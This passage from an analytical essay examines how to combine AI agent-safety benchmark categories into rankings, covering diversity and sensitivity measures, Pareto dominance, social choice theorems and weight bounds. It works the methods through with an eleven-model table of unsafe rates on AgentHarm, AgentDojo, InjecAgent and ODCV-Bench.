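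Adjustable weights are more transparent than hidden ones, and they let buyers with unusual concerns set their own trade-offs between harm categories. They help less when a regulator or journalist needs one answer, because most visitors are likely to see the default weights first and many may never change them, so someone still has to justify the defaults. A company could also quote whichever weights favor its own model, which is a good reason for a publisher to state and justify its preferred weights before the results come in.

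## The trade-off between varied categories and a stable ranking

A company can gain by quoting the weights that favor its model only if the harm categories rank the models differently. If they all give the same order, so does every set of positive weights. Zhang and Hardt studied 18 benchmarks of language and vision models and concluded that the more varied a benchmark's tasks are, the less stable its overall ranking is. The closest of the 18 to a safety suite is a set of tests for nudity in generated images, so whether the conclusion applies to safety suites depends on why it holds.

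### Diversity

Zhang and Hardt measure disagreement from rank sums. Let $R_i$ be the sum of model $i$'s ranks over $n$ tasks, and let $\bar{R}$ be the average of these sums over the $m$ models. Diversity is

$$D = 1 - \frac{12}{n^2(m^3-m)}\sum_{i=1}^{m}\left(R_i-\bar{R}\right)^2.$$

The subtracted term is Kendall's coefficient of concordance, a standard measure of agreement among several rankings. $D$ is 0 when all tasks agree, because the rank sums are then as far apart as possible. As tasks disagree more, a model's good ranks offset its bad ones, the sums move closer together, and $D$ rises toward 1. In Condorcet's pattern, each of the three models comes first, second and third once, so every rank sum is 6 and $D$ is 1.

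Zhang and Hardt say that a value of 1 indicates random rankings, but this is accurate only when there are many tasks. Without ties, the formula is equivalent to

$$D = \left(1-\frac{1}{n}\right)\left(1-\bar{\rho}\right),$$

where $\bar{\rho}$ is the average rank correlation between pairs of tasks (1 for the same order, 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for opposite orders). Unrelated rankings therefore have an average diversity of 0.75 with four tasks and 0.99 with 100. Higher values mean that the tasks tend to oppose each other. Diversity scores from suites of different sizes are hard to compare directly for this reason.

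### Sensitivity

Sensitivity is the most that supposedly irrelevant changes can alter the overall ranking. Zhang and Hardt use different changes for cardinal and ordinal benchmarks.

For cardinal benchmarks, the change is label noise. They imagine replacing some of a task's correct answers with random ones. In a safety test, the equivalent would be replacing some of the judge's verdicts with coin flips. Random answers give every model the same expected score, so the noise pulls the models' scores together without changing their expected order on the task. If a share $\alpha_j$ of the labels in task $j$ survives and $p_j$ is the score under random labels, model $i$'s total becomes

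$$\bar{s}'_i = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(\alpha_j s_{ij} + (1-\alpha_j)p_j\right).$$

Sensitivity is then

$$\max_{\alpha\in[\epsilon,1]^n}\tau(r,r'),$$

where $r$ is the original ranking, $r'$ is the ranking by the noisy totals, and $\epsilon$ is the smallest share of labels that must survive in any task. Zhang and Hardt define $\tau$ as the share of model pairs that the two rankings order differently, so 0 means no change and 1 means a complete reversal. (The usual Kendall's tau runs from 1 to −1 instead.) They also report the maximum rank change, which is the largest number of places any model moves, divided by $m-1$.

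For ordinal benchmarks, Zhang and Hardt test the ranking's stability by adding weaker models. They rank the top 20% of the models by mean win rate, then look for the subset of the other 80% whose addition most changes their order. This extends their nine-task example, in which adding one model broke a tie.

### Searching for the worst case

An exact search is rarely practical. About 54 of the 67 models in HELM's accuracy benchmark fall outside the top fifth, and they form roughly 18 quadrillion subsets (calculated from the published counts). Zhang and Hardt instead use gradient descent, which improves a solution in small steps.

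The number of reversed pairs changes in jumps as the noise levels vary, so it gives gradient descent no direction to follow. The algorithm therefore uses a smoother target. For each pair, it takes the score gap in favor of the model that originally ranked higher, and it adjusts the noise levels to shrink the sum of these gaps. A pair stops counting once its order has flipped. The algorithm also rescales the surviving shares to add up to 1, since it could otherwise shrink every gap to zero by filling all the tasks with noise. After 1,000 steps, it counts the pairs that have changed order.

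The ordinal version learns a probability of including each extra model, runs for 100 steps, and keeps the models whose probability is above one half.

The results are lower bounds on instability. Any reversal the algorithm finds is real, but other noise levels or extra models might cause more. The ordinal measure also understates instability because it ignores changes below the top fifth. A sensitivity of zero would therefore not prove that a benchmark satisfies independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

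### What Zhang and Hardt found

The seven cardinal benchmarks were GLUE, SuperGLUE, BIG-Bench Hard, MTEB, OpenLLM, MMLU and VTAB, with between 6 and 57 tasks each. The eleven ordinal benchmarks came from BigCode (code generation), HELM and HEIM (image generators). Zhang and Hardt added a constant benchmark, which repeats one task 100 times, and a random benchmark, in which the models get random scores on 100 tasks. They also made a cardinal benchmark from the image classification test ImageNet by splitting its classes into 20 random groups and treating each group as a task.

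For cardinal benchmarks, the correlation between diversity and sensitivity was 0.96 when measured by reversed pairs and 0.77 when measured by the maximum rank change. For ordinal benchmarks, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.50. The paper gives exact values for three of the cardinal benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Models | Diversity | Share of pairs reversed | Maximum rank change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
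| SuperGLUE | 8 | 28 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.33 |
| GLUE | 9 | 87 | 0.16 | 0.11 | 0.72 |
| OpenLLM | 6 | 100 | 0.82 | 0.54 | 0.86 |

GLUE and SuperGLUE test language understanding with fairly similar tasks. OpenLLM, a leaderboard for open models, mixes commonsense reasoning, mathematics and science questions. Noise could reverse the order of more than half of the pairs of models on OpenLLM, while a random shuffle would reverse half on average. Noise could also move one model about 85 places in the ranking.

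These figures allow for extreme noise. Zhang and Hardt set $\epsilon$ to 0.01 or less, so a task may keep as few as 1% of its labels. When every task had to keep at least half of its labels, OpenLLM's sensitivity fell from 0.54 to 0.13 and its maximum rank change fell from 0.86 to 0.45, which still lets one model move about 45 places.

### How much of this is true by construction

The term $(1-\alpha_j)p_j$ adds the same amount to every model's total, so it can't affect the order. The noisy ranking therefore orders models by a weighted mean of $s_{ij}$, with $\alpha_j$ as the weight of task $j$. This makes cardinal sensitivity the largest ranking change that different category weights can cause when one category may count at least a hundred times as much as another.

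The invented pair of models from the comparison of ordinal and cardinal rules shows that random verdicts in a category can affect the ranking in the same way as a lower weight for that category. Model A has unsafe rates of 0.02 in misuse and 0.30 in prompt injection, while model B has 0.06 and 0.20, so B has the lower average. If coin flips replace more than 60% of the verdicts on prompt injection, A has the lower average, as it would if prompt injection had less than 40% of the weight of misuse.

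Much of the trade-off follows from the definitions. Changing the weights can reverse the order of two models only if at least one category ranks them in the opposite order from the original ranking. If every category ranks the models in the same order, diversity and sensitivity are both zero. Giving one category a hundredfold weight comes close to ranking by that category alone. With 100 unrelated tasks and normally distributed scores, ranking by a single task reverses about 47% of the pairs relative to ranking by the average, so the random benchmark's instability is predictable without an experiment.

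The baselines also influence the fit, since they make up three of the ten cardinal points. By design, the constant benchmark is at zero on both measures and the random one is near the top. Points at the two ends of a line raise the correlation, and the main text doesn't report the correlation for the seven real benchmarks alone. ImageNet is a useful check that the measure stays low when tasks agree. Zhang and Hardt also take it as support for their choice of $\epsilon$, which seems a weaker inference. ImageNet shows that extreme weights do little harm when tasks agree, but that doesn't make extreme weights a reasonable test for the other benchmarks.

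The ordinal result is less tautological, because leaderboards do add models, but the evidence for it is more limited. Three of the eleven benchmarks share the same 67 language models and seven share the same 26 image generators, so the benchmarks are far from independent. The top fifth of 26 models is only five models, so the worst figures Zhang and Hardt single out, 0.4 of pairs reversed and a maximum rank change of 0.5, amount to four pairs out of ten and a move of two places (calculated from the published counts). They also had to estimate some ranks because scores were missing, and they suggest this may have weakened the correlation.

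The ordinal trade-off is also specific to the mean win rate. Under pairwise majority, adding a model never changes the order of an existing pair, so the same measure would be zero at any level of diversity. Diverse categories would instead make cycles more likely. Gordienko and colleagues found evidence of this in HELM's MMLU results. In their regressions, the regularities that rule out cycles were more common when the metrics agreed more closely and less common when there were more models.

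These objections still allow the modest claim that the choice of weights matters more when categories disagree. The size of the effect has to be measured for each suite, because diversity alone doesn't determine it. GLUE and SuperGLUE have nearly the same diversity, yet GLUE's maximum rank change is more than twice SuperGLUE's.

### When noise counts as diversity

Diversity doesn't show whether tests measure different things or measure the same thing badly. Suppose two models both have a true unsafe rate of 0.08 on a 50-item test, the size of the AgentHarm sample in Li and colleagues' study. Their scores would differ about 85% of the time (calculated from the binomial distribution), and the ranking would record a difference that doesn't exist. A suite made of several noisy copies of one test would look diverse because the copies would disagree about closely matched models.

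This probably explains part of OpenLLM's score. Zhang and Hardt note that its entrants are noisier because almost anyone can submit a model. They also kept only the top 100 of thousands of entries, which lowers agreement between tasks because a model that is weak on one task reaches the top 100 only if it is strong on others.

The noise in the sensitivity formula also differs from the noise in real safety tests. With only 50 items, a surviving share of 1% is half an item, so the claim that noise preserves the order within a test holds only on average. Real grading changes seem to be milder. *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (2026) ranked six models under 12 wordings of the judge's instructions. The mean Kendall's tau between rankings was 0.89 on the usual scale of −1 to 1, so two wordings disagreed on average about the order of fewer than one of the 15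 pairs of models. Most reversals involved the four models in the middle, while the safest and the least safe kept their places. Results within a single category could change much more, as the harmful rate for copyright requests varied by 39.6 percentage points across the wordings. Unlike Zhang and Hardt's label noise, a new wording may also affect some models more than others.

A publisher could estimate how much disagreement comes from noise by splitting one category's items into random halves and calculating the diversity between the halves. Disagreement between categories is evidence of real differences only to the extent it exceeds this level, after allowing for the number of tests. Zhang and Hardt's ImageNet split is similar, though its 20 parts contain different classes of images.

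Adding more tests doesn't necessarily make a ranking more stable. *Position* (2026), which argues for stricter evidence behind state-of-the-art claims, accepts that averaging over independent measurements reduces variance but objects that benchmark tasks often share data sources and design choices. Such tasks repeat each other's errors. For safety suites, tests that have too little in common are at least as serious a problem. Averaging cancels noise when tests measure the same ability with separate errors, but when they measure unrelated abilities, the average depends on which tests the publisher chose, however many items each test has.

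### The four safety tests

Li and colleagues' concordance of 0.10 corresponds to a diversity of 0.90. The rounded rates in their table give a concordance of 0.15 (diversity 0.85), or 0.19 (diversity 0.81) with the standard correction for ties. The difference may come from how ties were handled, since ten of the eleven models score zero on InjecAgent. All three concordance values are consistent with their conclusion that the agreement is no better than chance.

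A diversity of 0.90 looks more extreme than OpenLLM's 0.82, but the two suites have different numbers of tests. The table below adds the diversity that unrelated orders would give on average, and the average rank correlation between tests. (These columns, and the diversity of the two agent-safety suites, are calculated from the published figures without a correction for ties.)

| Suite | Tests | Diversity | Diversity of unrelated orders | Average rank correlation |
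|---|---|---|---|---|
| SuperGLUE | 8 | 0.13 | 0.88 | 0.85 |
| GLUE | 9 | 0.16 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| R-Judge, InjecAgent and AgentHarm | 3 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| OpenLLM | 6 | 0.82 | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| AgentHarm, AgentDojo, InjecAgent and ODCV-Bench | 4 | 0.85 | 0.75 | −0.13 |

The third row uses results from *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026), which compared 18 models from 2024 and 2025 on three agent-safety tests. One of them, R-Judge, tests whether a model recognizes unsafe behavior in stored records of agents at work, and the table uses the share of harmless records that each model correctly identified as harmless. Compared with the level for unrelated rankings, both this suite and Li and colleagues' show little or no agreement, although by diversity alone these three tests seem much more alike than Li and colleagues' four.

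The slightly negative correlation in the last row is weak evidence that the four tests oppose each other, because eleven models are too few to tell. At an earlier stage of their study, for example, Wang and colleagues found a correlation of −0.64 between R-Judge and AgentHarm across seven models, which looked like a trade-off between two kinds of safety. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When they drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Removing a single developer's models from the 18 gave correlations from −0.22 to +0.39, depending on the developer.

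Other safety results show much more agreement between categories. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) found high positive correlations across 18 harm categories, meaning that a model's performance in one category predicts its performance in the others. The paper also reports a concordance of 0.46, but that figure measures whether the same categories are difficult for different models, not whether the categories rank the models alike. If a publisher's categories all measure refusal of harmful requests, its ranking may therefore be fairly stable. Rankings are less stable for suites that combine refusal with resistance to injected instructions or to performance pressure.

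The eleven-model table has only four tests, so its sensitivity can be roughly calculated by hand from the published rates. Giving ODCV-Bench 100 times the weight of each other test reverses 20 of the 55 pairs relative to the plain mean, so sensitivity is at least 0.36. Giving AgentDojo that weight moves Grok 4.20 from last place to first, the largest rank change possible. Doubling AgentDojo's weight reverses only 8 pairs and raises Grok 4.20 to sixth. The resulting sensitivity of 0.15 is close to OpenLLM's 0.13 under the same twofold limit.

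### Dropping the categories that disagree

If disagreement between tests makes a ranking unstable, a publisher could stabilize it by removing the tests whose results differ most from the others. In the eleven-model table, AgentDojo is the obvious one to remove. Removing it lowers diversity from 0.85 to 0.58, below the 0.67 expected from three unrelated tests, and lowers sensitivity from at least 0.36 to 0.22 (calculated from the published rates).

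It also puts Claude Opus 4.6 first and GPT-5.4 second by plain mean. The new ranking is more stable because it no longer counts AgentDojo, where both models have an unsafe rate of 1.00. Zhang and Hardt's measures would show only the gain in stability. They point out that a single task copied many times gives a perfectly robust benchmark, which is why they pair sensitivity with diversity.

Disagreement alone seems a bad reason to drop a category. A flaw in the test is a better reason. Wang and colleagues found one in R-Judge, whose headline score is F1, which combines how many unsafe records a model catches with how often the records it flags are unsafe. A program that labeled every record "unsafe" would score 0.690, higher than five of the 21 models tested, although all five can tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. A ranking based on F1 can therefore disagree with other tests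 because of the scoring rule. The remedy is to change the rule, for instance to balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on safe and unsafe records and would give the same program 0.5.

Duplicated tests are another legitimate concern, and reweighting can address them without dropping any tests. *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces* (2025) proposes placing tasks in a space where similar tasks lie close together and calculating weights from their positions, so that having many near-copies doesn't give them extra influence. The publisher still has to define similarity. AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test prompt injection, so a measure based on content would make them share weight. A measure based on results would treat them as dissimilar, since Grok 4.20 is the safest of the eleven models on one and the least safe on the other. For a safety suite, content seems the better basis, because the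 weights then don't depend on which models were tested.

A publisher can also keep every category and report how far the weights have to move before the leader changes. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) does this for VTAB, an image benchmark that is also one of Zhang and Hardt's seven. VTAB has three groups of tasks, so each set of weights is a point in a triangle. The paper colors each point by the model that ranks first under those weights and accounts for whether its lead over the second model exceeds the statistical uncertainty. For many weightings, the top two models were not meaningfully different.

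In the eleven-model table, five models can come first under some set of positive weights: Qwen 3.5 Plus, GPT-OSS-20B, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Grok 4.20. But Qwen 3.5 Plus stays first under a weight bound of two, meaning that no test has more than twice the weight of another (calculated from the published rates, ignoring sampling error). The lower places can still change considerably under this bound, but a buyer who wants only the top model faces less instability than you would expect from the sensitivity figure of 0.15. Sampling error makes this less certain, because Qwen 3.5 Plus's lead over GPT-OSS-20B is less than 0.002 under some of the allowed weights.

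## Pareto dominance and the models it leaves unranked

Qwen 3.5 Plus comes first in the eleven-model table only while the weights on the four tests stay within certain limits, but a few comparisons hold under any weights. GPT-OSS-20B has a lower unsafe rate than Minimax M2.7 on AgentHarm (0.06 against 0.12), AgentDojo (0.55 against 0.89) and ODCV-Bench (0.33 against 0.35), and both score zero on InjecAgent, so no weighting can put Minimax M2.7 ahead.

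GPT-OSS-20B Pareto-dominates the other model because it is at least as safe in every harm category and safer in at least one. Two models are incomparable when neither dominates the other. The Pareto front, or undominated set, contains every model that no other model in the comparison dominates.

### Drawing the order

In the eleven-model table, dominance ranks 9 of the 55 pairs and leaves 6 of the 11 models undominated (calculated from the published rates):

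| Undominated model | Models it dominates |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen 3.5 35B |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Minimax M2.7, Qwen 3.5 35B |
| GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| GLM-5.1 | Kimi K2.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | none |

A partial order is easier to read as a diagram. Each model sits above every model it dominates. A line joins the two unless a path through other models already connects them, so A dominates B if a downward path leads from A to B. The eleven models form two rows, with the six undominated models on top, the other five below and nine lines between them. Grok 4.20 is in the top row but has no lines, because it doesn't dominate any other model.

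Rodemann and Blocher (2024), in *Partial Rankings of Optimizers*, use diagrams like this to compare optimizers, the algorithms that adjust a neural network during training. They judged three optimizers by final performance and speed on each of eight training problems, which produced a partial order for each problem. Instead of merging these into one ranking, they measured how typical each order was of the collection. The least typical came from an older kind of network trained on *War and Peace*. A safety publisher with several measures per category, such as frequency and severity, could look for unusual categories in the same way.

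One of the nine lines is doubtful, because GLM-5.1 dominates Kimi K2.5 only if their AgentDojo rates, both 0.97 after rounding, are equal. Li and colleagues give confidence intervals of 0.94–0.99 for GLM-5.1 and 0.94–0.98 for Kimi K2.5. By the interval formula, one more successful attack out of 250 against GLM-5.1 than against Kimi K2.5 would produce this difference. If that is the explanation, neither model dominates the other, so dominance ranks only eight pairs and Kimi K2.5 is a seventh undominated model.

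### What every weighted average agrees on

Dominance is closely tied to the weighted mean. A dominates B exactly when every set of positive weights gives A the lower (safer) score. The proof is short. Let $a_j$ and $b_j$ be the unsafe rates of A and B in category $j$, and let $w_j$ be the weight of that category. A's lead over B is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} w_j\,(b_j - a_j).$$

If A dominates B, no term in this sum is negative and at least one is positive, so A ranks above B for any positive weights.

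For the other direction, suppose that A leads under every set of positive weights but is less safe than B in some category $k$, by an amount $\delta$. Give category $k$ a weight of 1 and every other category a weight of $\epsilon > 0$. Unsafe rates lie between 0 and 1, so the other $n-1$ categories can add at most $(n-1)\epsilon$ to A's lead, while category $k$ subtracts $\delta$. When $\epsilon$ is smaller than $\delta/(n-1)$, B leads, which contradicts the assumption. So A is at least as safe as B in every category. The two models can't tie in every category, because their scores would then be equal, so A is safer in at least one category and dominates B.

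The order of an unranked pair therefore depends on the weights. For example, Claude Opus 4.6 has a lower average than GPT-5.4, but GPT-5.4 ranks ahead if AgentHarm has more than six times the weight of ODCV-Bench.

Economists have proved much the same result for composite indices such as the United Nations' Human Development Index (HDI), which traditionally averaged scores for health, education and standard of living. In *Rank Robustness of Composite Indices*, Foster, McGillivray and Seth (2012) call a comparison between two countries fully robust if no choice of weights reverses it. They show that full robustness requires one country to score at least as high as the other on every component.

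They also point out that full robustness doesn't depend on the scales of the components. A publisher could rescale each column separately, even nonlinearly, and as long as the order within each column stayed the same, each model would dominate the same models as before. Unlike the mean, the Pareto order therefore doesn't need comparable units across categories.

In the same paper, Foster and his coauthors prove that a partial order is the set of comparisons on which some fixed collection of weightings agrees if it follows dominance, changes continuously with the scores, and ranks two alternatives the same way after both are mixed in equal proportion with a third. A publisher who accepts these conditions and wants to rank more pairs than the Pareto order does, but not all of them, therefore has to choose a collection of weightings, even if the method has no explicit weights.

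Being undominated is weaker than being the best under some weights. GLM-5.1 is undominated, but no set of positive weights puts it first. To see why, imagine sending each task at random to Claude Opus 4.6 with 90% probability and to Qwen 3.5 Plus with 10% probability. The expected unsafe rates of this mix are all at or below those of GLM-5.1 (calculated from the published rates):

| | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
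|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% Claude Opus 4.6, 10% Qwen 3.5 Plus | 0.058 | 0.950 | 0.000 | 0.144 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.120 | 0.970 | 0.000 | 0.250 |

The mix dominates GLM-5.1, so it has the lower weighted mean under any positive weights. Its weighted mean is an average of the two models' weighted means, so at least one of them is also below GLM-5.1's. Which one depends on the weights, and that's why neither model dominates GLM-5.1 alone. Any mix with between about 46% and 94% Claude Opus 4.6 dominates GLM-5.1.

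This doesn't rule out GLM-5.1 for every buyer. It is the only one of the eleven models with an AgentDojo rate of 0.97 or less and an ODCV-Bench rate of 0.25 or less, so a buyer with exactly those limits would have to pick it. But 0.97 is not a reassuring rate, and the case for GLM-5.1 depends on a gap of 0.03 on one test.

### Vetoes in place of a dictator

Arrow's theorem requires a complete ranking, whereas the Pareto order is transitive but can leave models unranked. *Arrow's theorem with social quasi-orderings* (Weymark, 1984) shows which rules are possible when rankings must be transitive but need not be complete. With categories in place of people, suppose a rule accepts every pattern of category rankings and satisfies weak Pareto and independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA). Then exactly one group of categories forms an oligarchy, meaning that the rule ranks one model above another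 whenever every member of the group does. Allan Gibbard's theorem also yields an oligarchy, but when two members disagree about a pair of models, Gibbard's rules call it a tie and Weymark's leave the pair unranked.

The proof starts from the smallest decisive group of categories. Suppose some categories in that group find x safer than y and the rest don't. Bring in a third model z, with these rankings:

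| Categories | Order, safest first |
|---|---|
| In the group, x safer than y | x, z, y |
| In the group, y safer than x | y, x, z |
| In the group, x and y level | x and y level, then z |
| Outside the group | z above y, with x anywhere |

1. The whole group finds x safer than z, so x ranks above z.
2. If y ranked above x or level with it, transitivity would put y above z.
3. The only categories that find y safer than z are the members of the group that don't find x safer than y. They would have prevailed against all the others, which would make them a smaller decisive group. But the group was already the smallest.

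So y can't rank above x or level with it. If y is safer in another category in the group, the same argument stops x from ranking above y, and the pair has to stay unranked. Arrow's proof could go on to shrink the group to a single category because completeness required the rule to order the pair.

A dictatorship is an oligarchy with one member. At the other extreme, Pareto dominance gives every category a veto. It is the only rule that satisfies all the conditions once Weymark adds two more. The first is that the rule must treat all categories alike. The second is that it must rank x above y whenever x is at least as safe in every category and safer in at least one, and rank them equally when they tie in every category.

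He describes a trade-off between spreading power widely and ranking many pairs, which is easy to see in the eleven-model table. If only AgentHarm counts, the rule ranks 50 of the 55 pairs, and the other five are ties. Adding vetoes one at a time gives these counts (calculated from the published rates):

| Tests with a veto | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|
| AgentHarm | 50 |
| AgentHarm and ODCV-Bench | 36 |
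| AgentHarm and AgentDojo | 25 |
| AgentDojo and ODCV-Bench | 15 |
| All four | 9 |

Gibbard objected to giving everyone a veto because "social decision is paralyzed by the slightest controversy" (quoted in Duddy and Piggins 2016, *Oligarchy and soft incompleteness*). His objection has less force for a safety table than for a government. When a legislature can't decide, the old law stays in place, but a buyer who sees an unranked pair can still choose between the two models by looking at the categories that matter to them. However, a shortlist of six models out of eleven doesn't help the buyer much.

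Vetoes remain even under a weaker consistency requirement. Blair and Pollak (1982) studied rules that only have to avoid cycles. Under these rules, when there are more alternatives than voters, as with eleven models and four tests, at least one voter can veto at least a certain number of the pairwise decisions. As the number of alternatives grows, the share of pairs that some voter can veto approaches 100%.

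Printing unranked models as ties would be a mistake. GPT-OSS-20B and GLM-5.1 are incomparable, and so are GLM-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. If both pairs were ties, GPT-OSS-20B and Gemini 3.1 Pro would also have to tie, but GPT-OSS-20B dominates Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Duddy and Piggins suggest a softer version, in which the strength of "x is above y" is the share of voters (here, tests) that prefer x. In the table, this would distinguish lopsided conflicts from even ones. Each of the other ten models is safer than Grok 4.20 on three tests out of four, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 each win one test and tie on two. The shares are useful as a note beside an unranked pair, but high shares for x above y and y above z don't guarantee a high share for x above z, since every step of the cycle in Condorcet's pattern has a share of two thirds.

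### Why more categories rank fewer pairs

Suppose there are $d$ categories with no ties, and each is equally likely to favor either of two models, independently of the others. The chance that all of them favor A is $(1/2)^d$, and the chance that all favor B is the same. The chance that one model dominates the other is therefore

$$2\times\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^d = 2^{\,1-d}.$$

If scores in different categories were unrelated and never tied, one model would Pareto-dominate the other in half of all pairs with two categories, one in 8 with four, and one in 2,048 with twelve. AILuminate's 109 models make 5,886 pairs, so under these assumptions dominance across its 12 categories would rank about three of them (calculated from the published counts).

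The eleven-model table is close to this pattern, so the four tests look unrelated as far as dominance goes. Ten models tie on InjecAgent, which leaves three tests to decide dominance among them. If those three were unrelated, dominance would rank a quarter of the ten models' 45 pairs, or about 11, and it ranks nine. Eleven models compared on three unrelated tests would have 5.3 undominated models on average, assuming no ties, and the table has six.

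Dominance ranks more pairs of models when the categories tend to order the models the same way. With two categories and no ties, the share of pairs it ranks is $(1+\tau)/2$, where $\tau$ is Kendall's tau, which runs from −1 to 1. A tau of 0.6 would leave 80% of pairs ranked, compared with half at a tau of 0. *Composite Indices* (Foster, McGillivray and Seth, 2013) proves links of this kind between robust comparisons and the statistical association among an index's components, and examines the HDI and indices of economic freedom and environmental performance. A safety suite whose categories all test refusal of harmful requests would probably keep many of its pairs ranked.

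The Pareto order ranks the most pairs of models when the harm categories agree, and a plain average is also fairly stable in that case. When the categories conflict, the Pareto order avoids misleading rankings mostly by leaving models unranked.

Any model that is alone in first place in one category is undominated, however badly it does in the others. Grok 4.20 is undominated because of its AgentDojo rate alone, although it comes last on the other three tests. A model can also be undominated without coming first in any category. Li and colleagues report rates for Llama 4 Maverick, the missing twelfth model, of 0.92 on AgentDojo, 0.42 on InjecAgent and 0.16 on ODCV-Bench. Its InjecAgent rate is 21 times the next highest. But only Claude Opus 4.6 has a lower ODCV-Bench rate, and Claude Opus 4.6 does worse on AgentDojo, so Llama 4 Maverick would be undominated whatever it scored on AgentHarm.

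Dominance also depends on which columns are included. An agent that refused every task would score zero on all four tests and dominate all eleven models. Li and colleagues found that 24 of the 40 agent-safety benchmarks they surveyed measure only safety, not usefulness. Adding a usefulness column would make the agent that refuses everything incomparable with the rest, which seems right, but it would also remove some of the nine existing comparisons.

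### Successive fronts as ranks

*Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation* (Schuff, Adel and colleagues, 2022) proposes a way to turn the Pareto order into a ranking, for systems that answer questions and explain their answers. All undominated systems share first place. The publisher then removes them, gives second place to the undominated systems among the rest, and repeats this until every system has a place.

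They tried this on 15 systems for HotpotQA, a test in which a system answers a question and picks out the sentences that support its answer. Ten were real entries and five were artificial, built partly from the reference answers. On six human measures, such as usability, mental effort and completion time, the method sorted the systems into only three ranks, with eight in first, six in second and one in third. On automatic scores, several of which are variants of the same comparison with the reference answers, it produced seven ranks, with one system in first.

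One of the eight systems sharing first place on the human measures gave random answers alongside the correct supporting sentences. It counted as undominated because no other system matched it on all six measures. Schuff and colleagues acknowledge that a developer could reach the first front by optimizing a single score, and that the fronts can collapse into one when there are many scores and few systems. They recommend adding scores only when the number of systems also grows. A safety publisher can't easily follow this advice, because it needs to add categories for new harms even when there are no new models.

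In the eleven-model table, the method ranks the six undominated models first and the other five second. These ranks imply more than dominance supports. Grok 4.20 ranks first and GPT-OSS-120B second, although GPT-OSS-120B is safer on three tests and only 0.10 worse on AgentDojo. At least one first-ranked model dominates each second-ranked model, but in most pairs across the two ranks, neither model dominates the other. Schuff and colleagues blur this when they describe the strengths of first-ranked systems as dominating the systems in other ranks.

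A model's place also depends on which other models are included. If GLM-5.1 were removed, nothing would dominate Kimi K2.5, which would move from second place to first. It would then rank above GPT-OSS-120B, with which it had been tied, although neither model's results had changed. Successive fronts use only the order within each category and always produce a complete ranking, so they must violate at least one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem, and here they violate IIA. Dominance between two models doesn't change when others are added or removed, so a publisher who uses fronts should also print the diagram.

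### Limiting the weights

The Pareto order ranks one model above another only if it scores higher under every positive weighting, including weightings that nobody would defend. Grok 4.20 scores above Qwen 3.5 Plus only if AgentDojo counts more than 10.3 times as much as each other test. Seth and McGillivray (2018), in *Composite indices, alternative weights, and comparison robustness*, argue that weightings which let one component determine the result defeat the purpose of measuring several. A publisher that rules out such weightings can rank more pairs of models.

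A weight bound $r$ says that no category may count more than $r$ times as much as another. Only the ratios matter, so each weight can be taken to lie between 1 and $r$. To test whether A always stays ahead of B, look for the weighting that is worst for A. It gives a weight of 1 to each category where A is safer and $r$ to each category where B is safer. If A survives this weighting, it survives all the others. A is therefore never behind B under any allowed weighting exactly when

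$$\sum_{j:\,a_j<b_j}(b_j-a_j)\;\ge\; r\sum_{j:\,a_j>b_j}(a_j-b_j).$$

The sum of A's advantages must be at least $r$ times the sum of its disadvantages. With $r=1$, this rule compares plain averages. As $r$ grows without limit, it becomes Pareto dominance, which allows A no disadvantages.

Take Qwen 3.5 Plus and Claude Opus 4.6. Qwen 3.5 Plus is 0.02 better on AgentHarm and 0.50 better on AgentDojo, for a total of 0.52. It is 0.24 worse on ODCV-Bench. The ratio is 2.17, so Qwen 3.5 Plus stays ahead under any bound up to 2.17. Doing this for every pair gives the following (calculated from the published rates):

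| Weight bound | Pairs ranked (of 55) | Models with none ranked above them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain average) | 54 | 1 |
| 1.5 | 50 | 1 |
| 2 | 43 | 1 |
| 3 | 34 | 3 |
| 5 | 25 | 3 |
| 10 | 17 | 5 |
| None (Pareto order) | 9 | 6 |

With a bound of 2, GPT-OSS-20B ranks second to Qwen 3.5 Plus under every allowed weighting. GPT-OSS-20B's advantages over GPT-OSS-120B add up to exactly twice its disadvantages, so the two tie at one extreme of the allowed weightings, and a slightly looser bound leaves them unranked. Five of the 12 unranked pairs involve Grok 4.20, whose rank depends heavily on the weight given to AgentDojo.

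In their work on composite indices, Seth and McGillivray set the limits differently, fixing a minimum and a maximum share of the weight for each component. They show that a comparison holds everywhere in the allowed region if it holds at the corners, where the weights are as unequal as the limits permit. If each of the four safety tests must have between 20% and 40% of the weight, there are four corners to check, each giving one test 40% and the other three 20% each. For the eleven models, these limits rank the same 43 pairs as a bound of 2.

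Foster and colleagues start with a preferred set of weights and ask how much confidence in it a comparison needs. A confidence of 80% means that 80% of the final weighting comes from the preferred weights and 20% from any other weights. With equal preferred weights on four tests, this again allows each test between 20% and 40%. For each comparison, their method gives the largest share that can come from other weights without reversing the order. If $m$ is the gap between the two averages and $c$ is the largest gap in the other direction in any one category, that share is $m/(m+c)$. It is 0.23 for Qwen 3.5 Plus's lead over Claude Opus 4.6, 0.25 for its lead over GPT-OSS-20B and 0.70 for its lead over Grok 4.20 (calculated from the published rates). A leaderboard could easily print these numbers next to the ranks.

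In the working-paper version of their study, Seth and McGillivray (2016) found that more than two-thirds of the improvements in countries' HDI scores between 1980 and 2013 were not robust to the other weights they allowed. Comparing a model with its predecessor is similar to comparing a country with its own past. If the new version is better in some categories and worse in others, a better average may depend on the weights.

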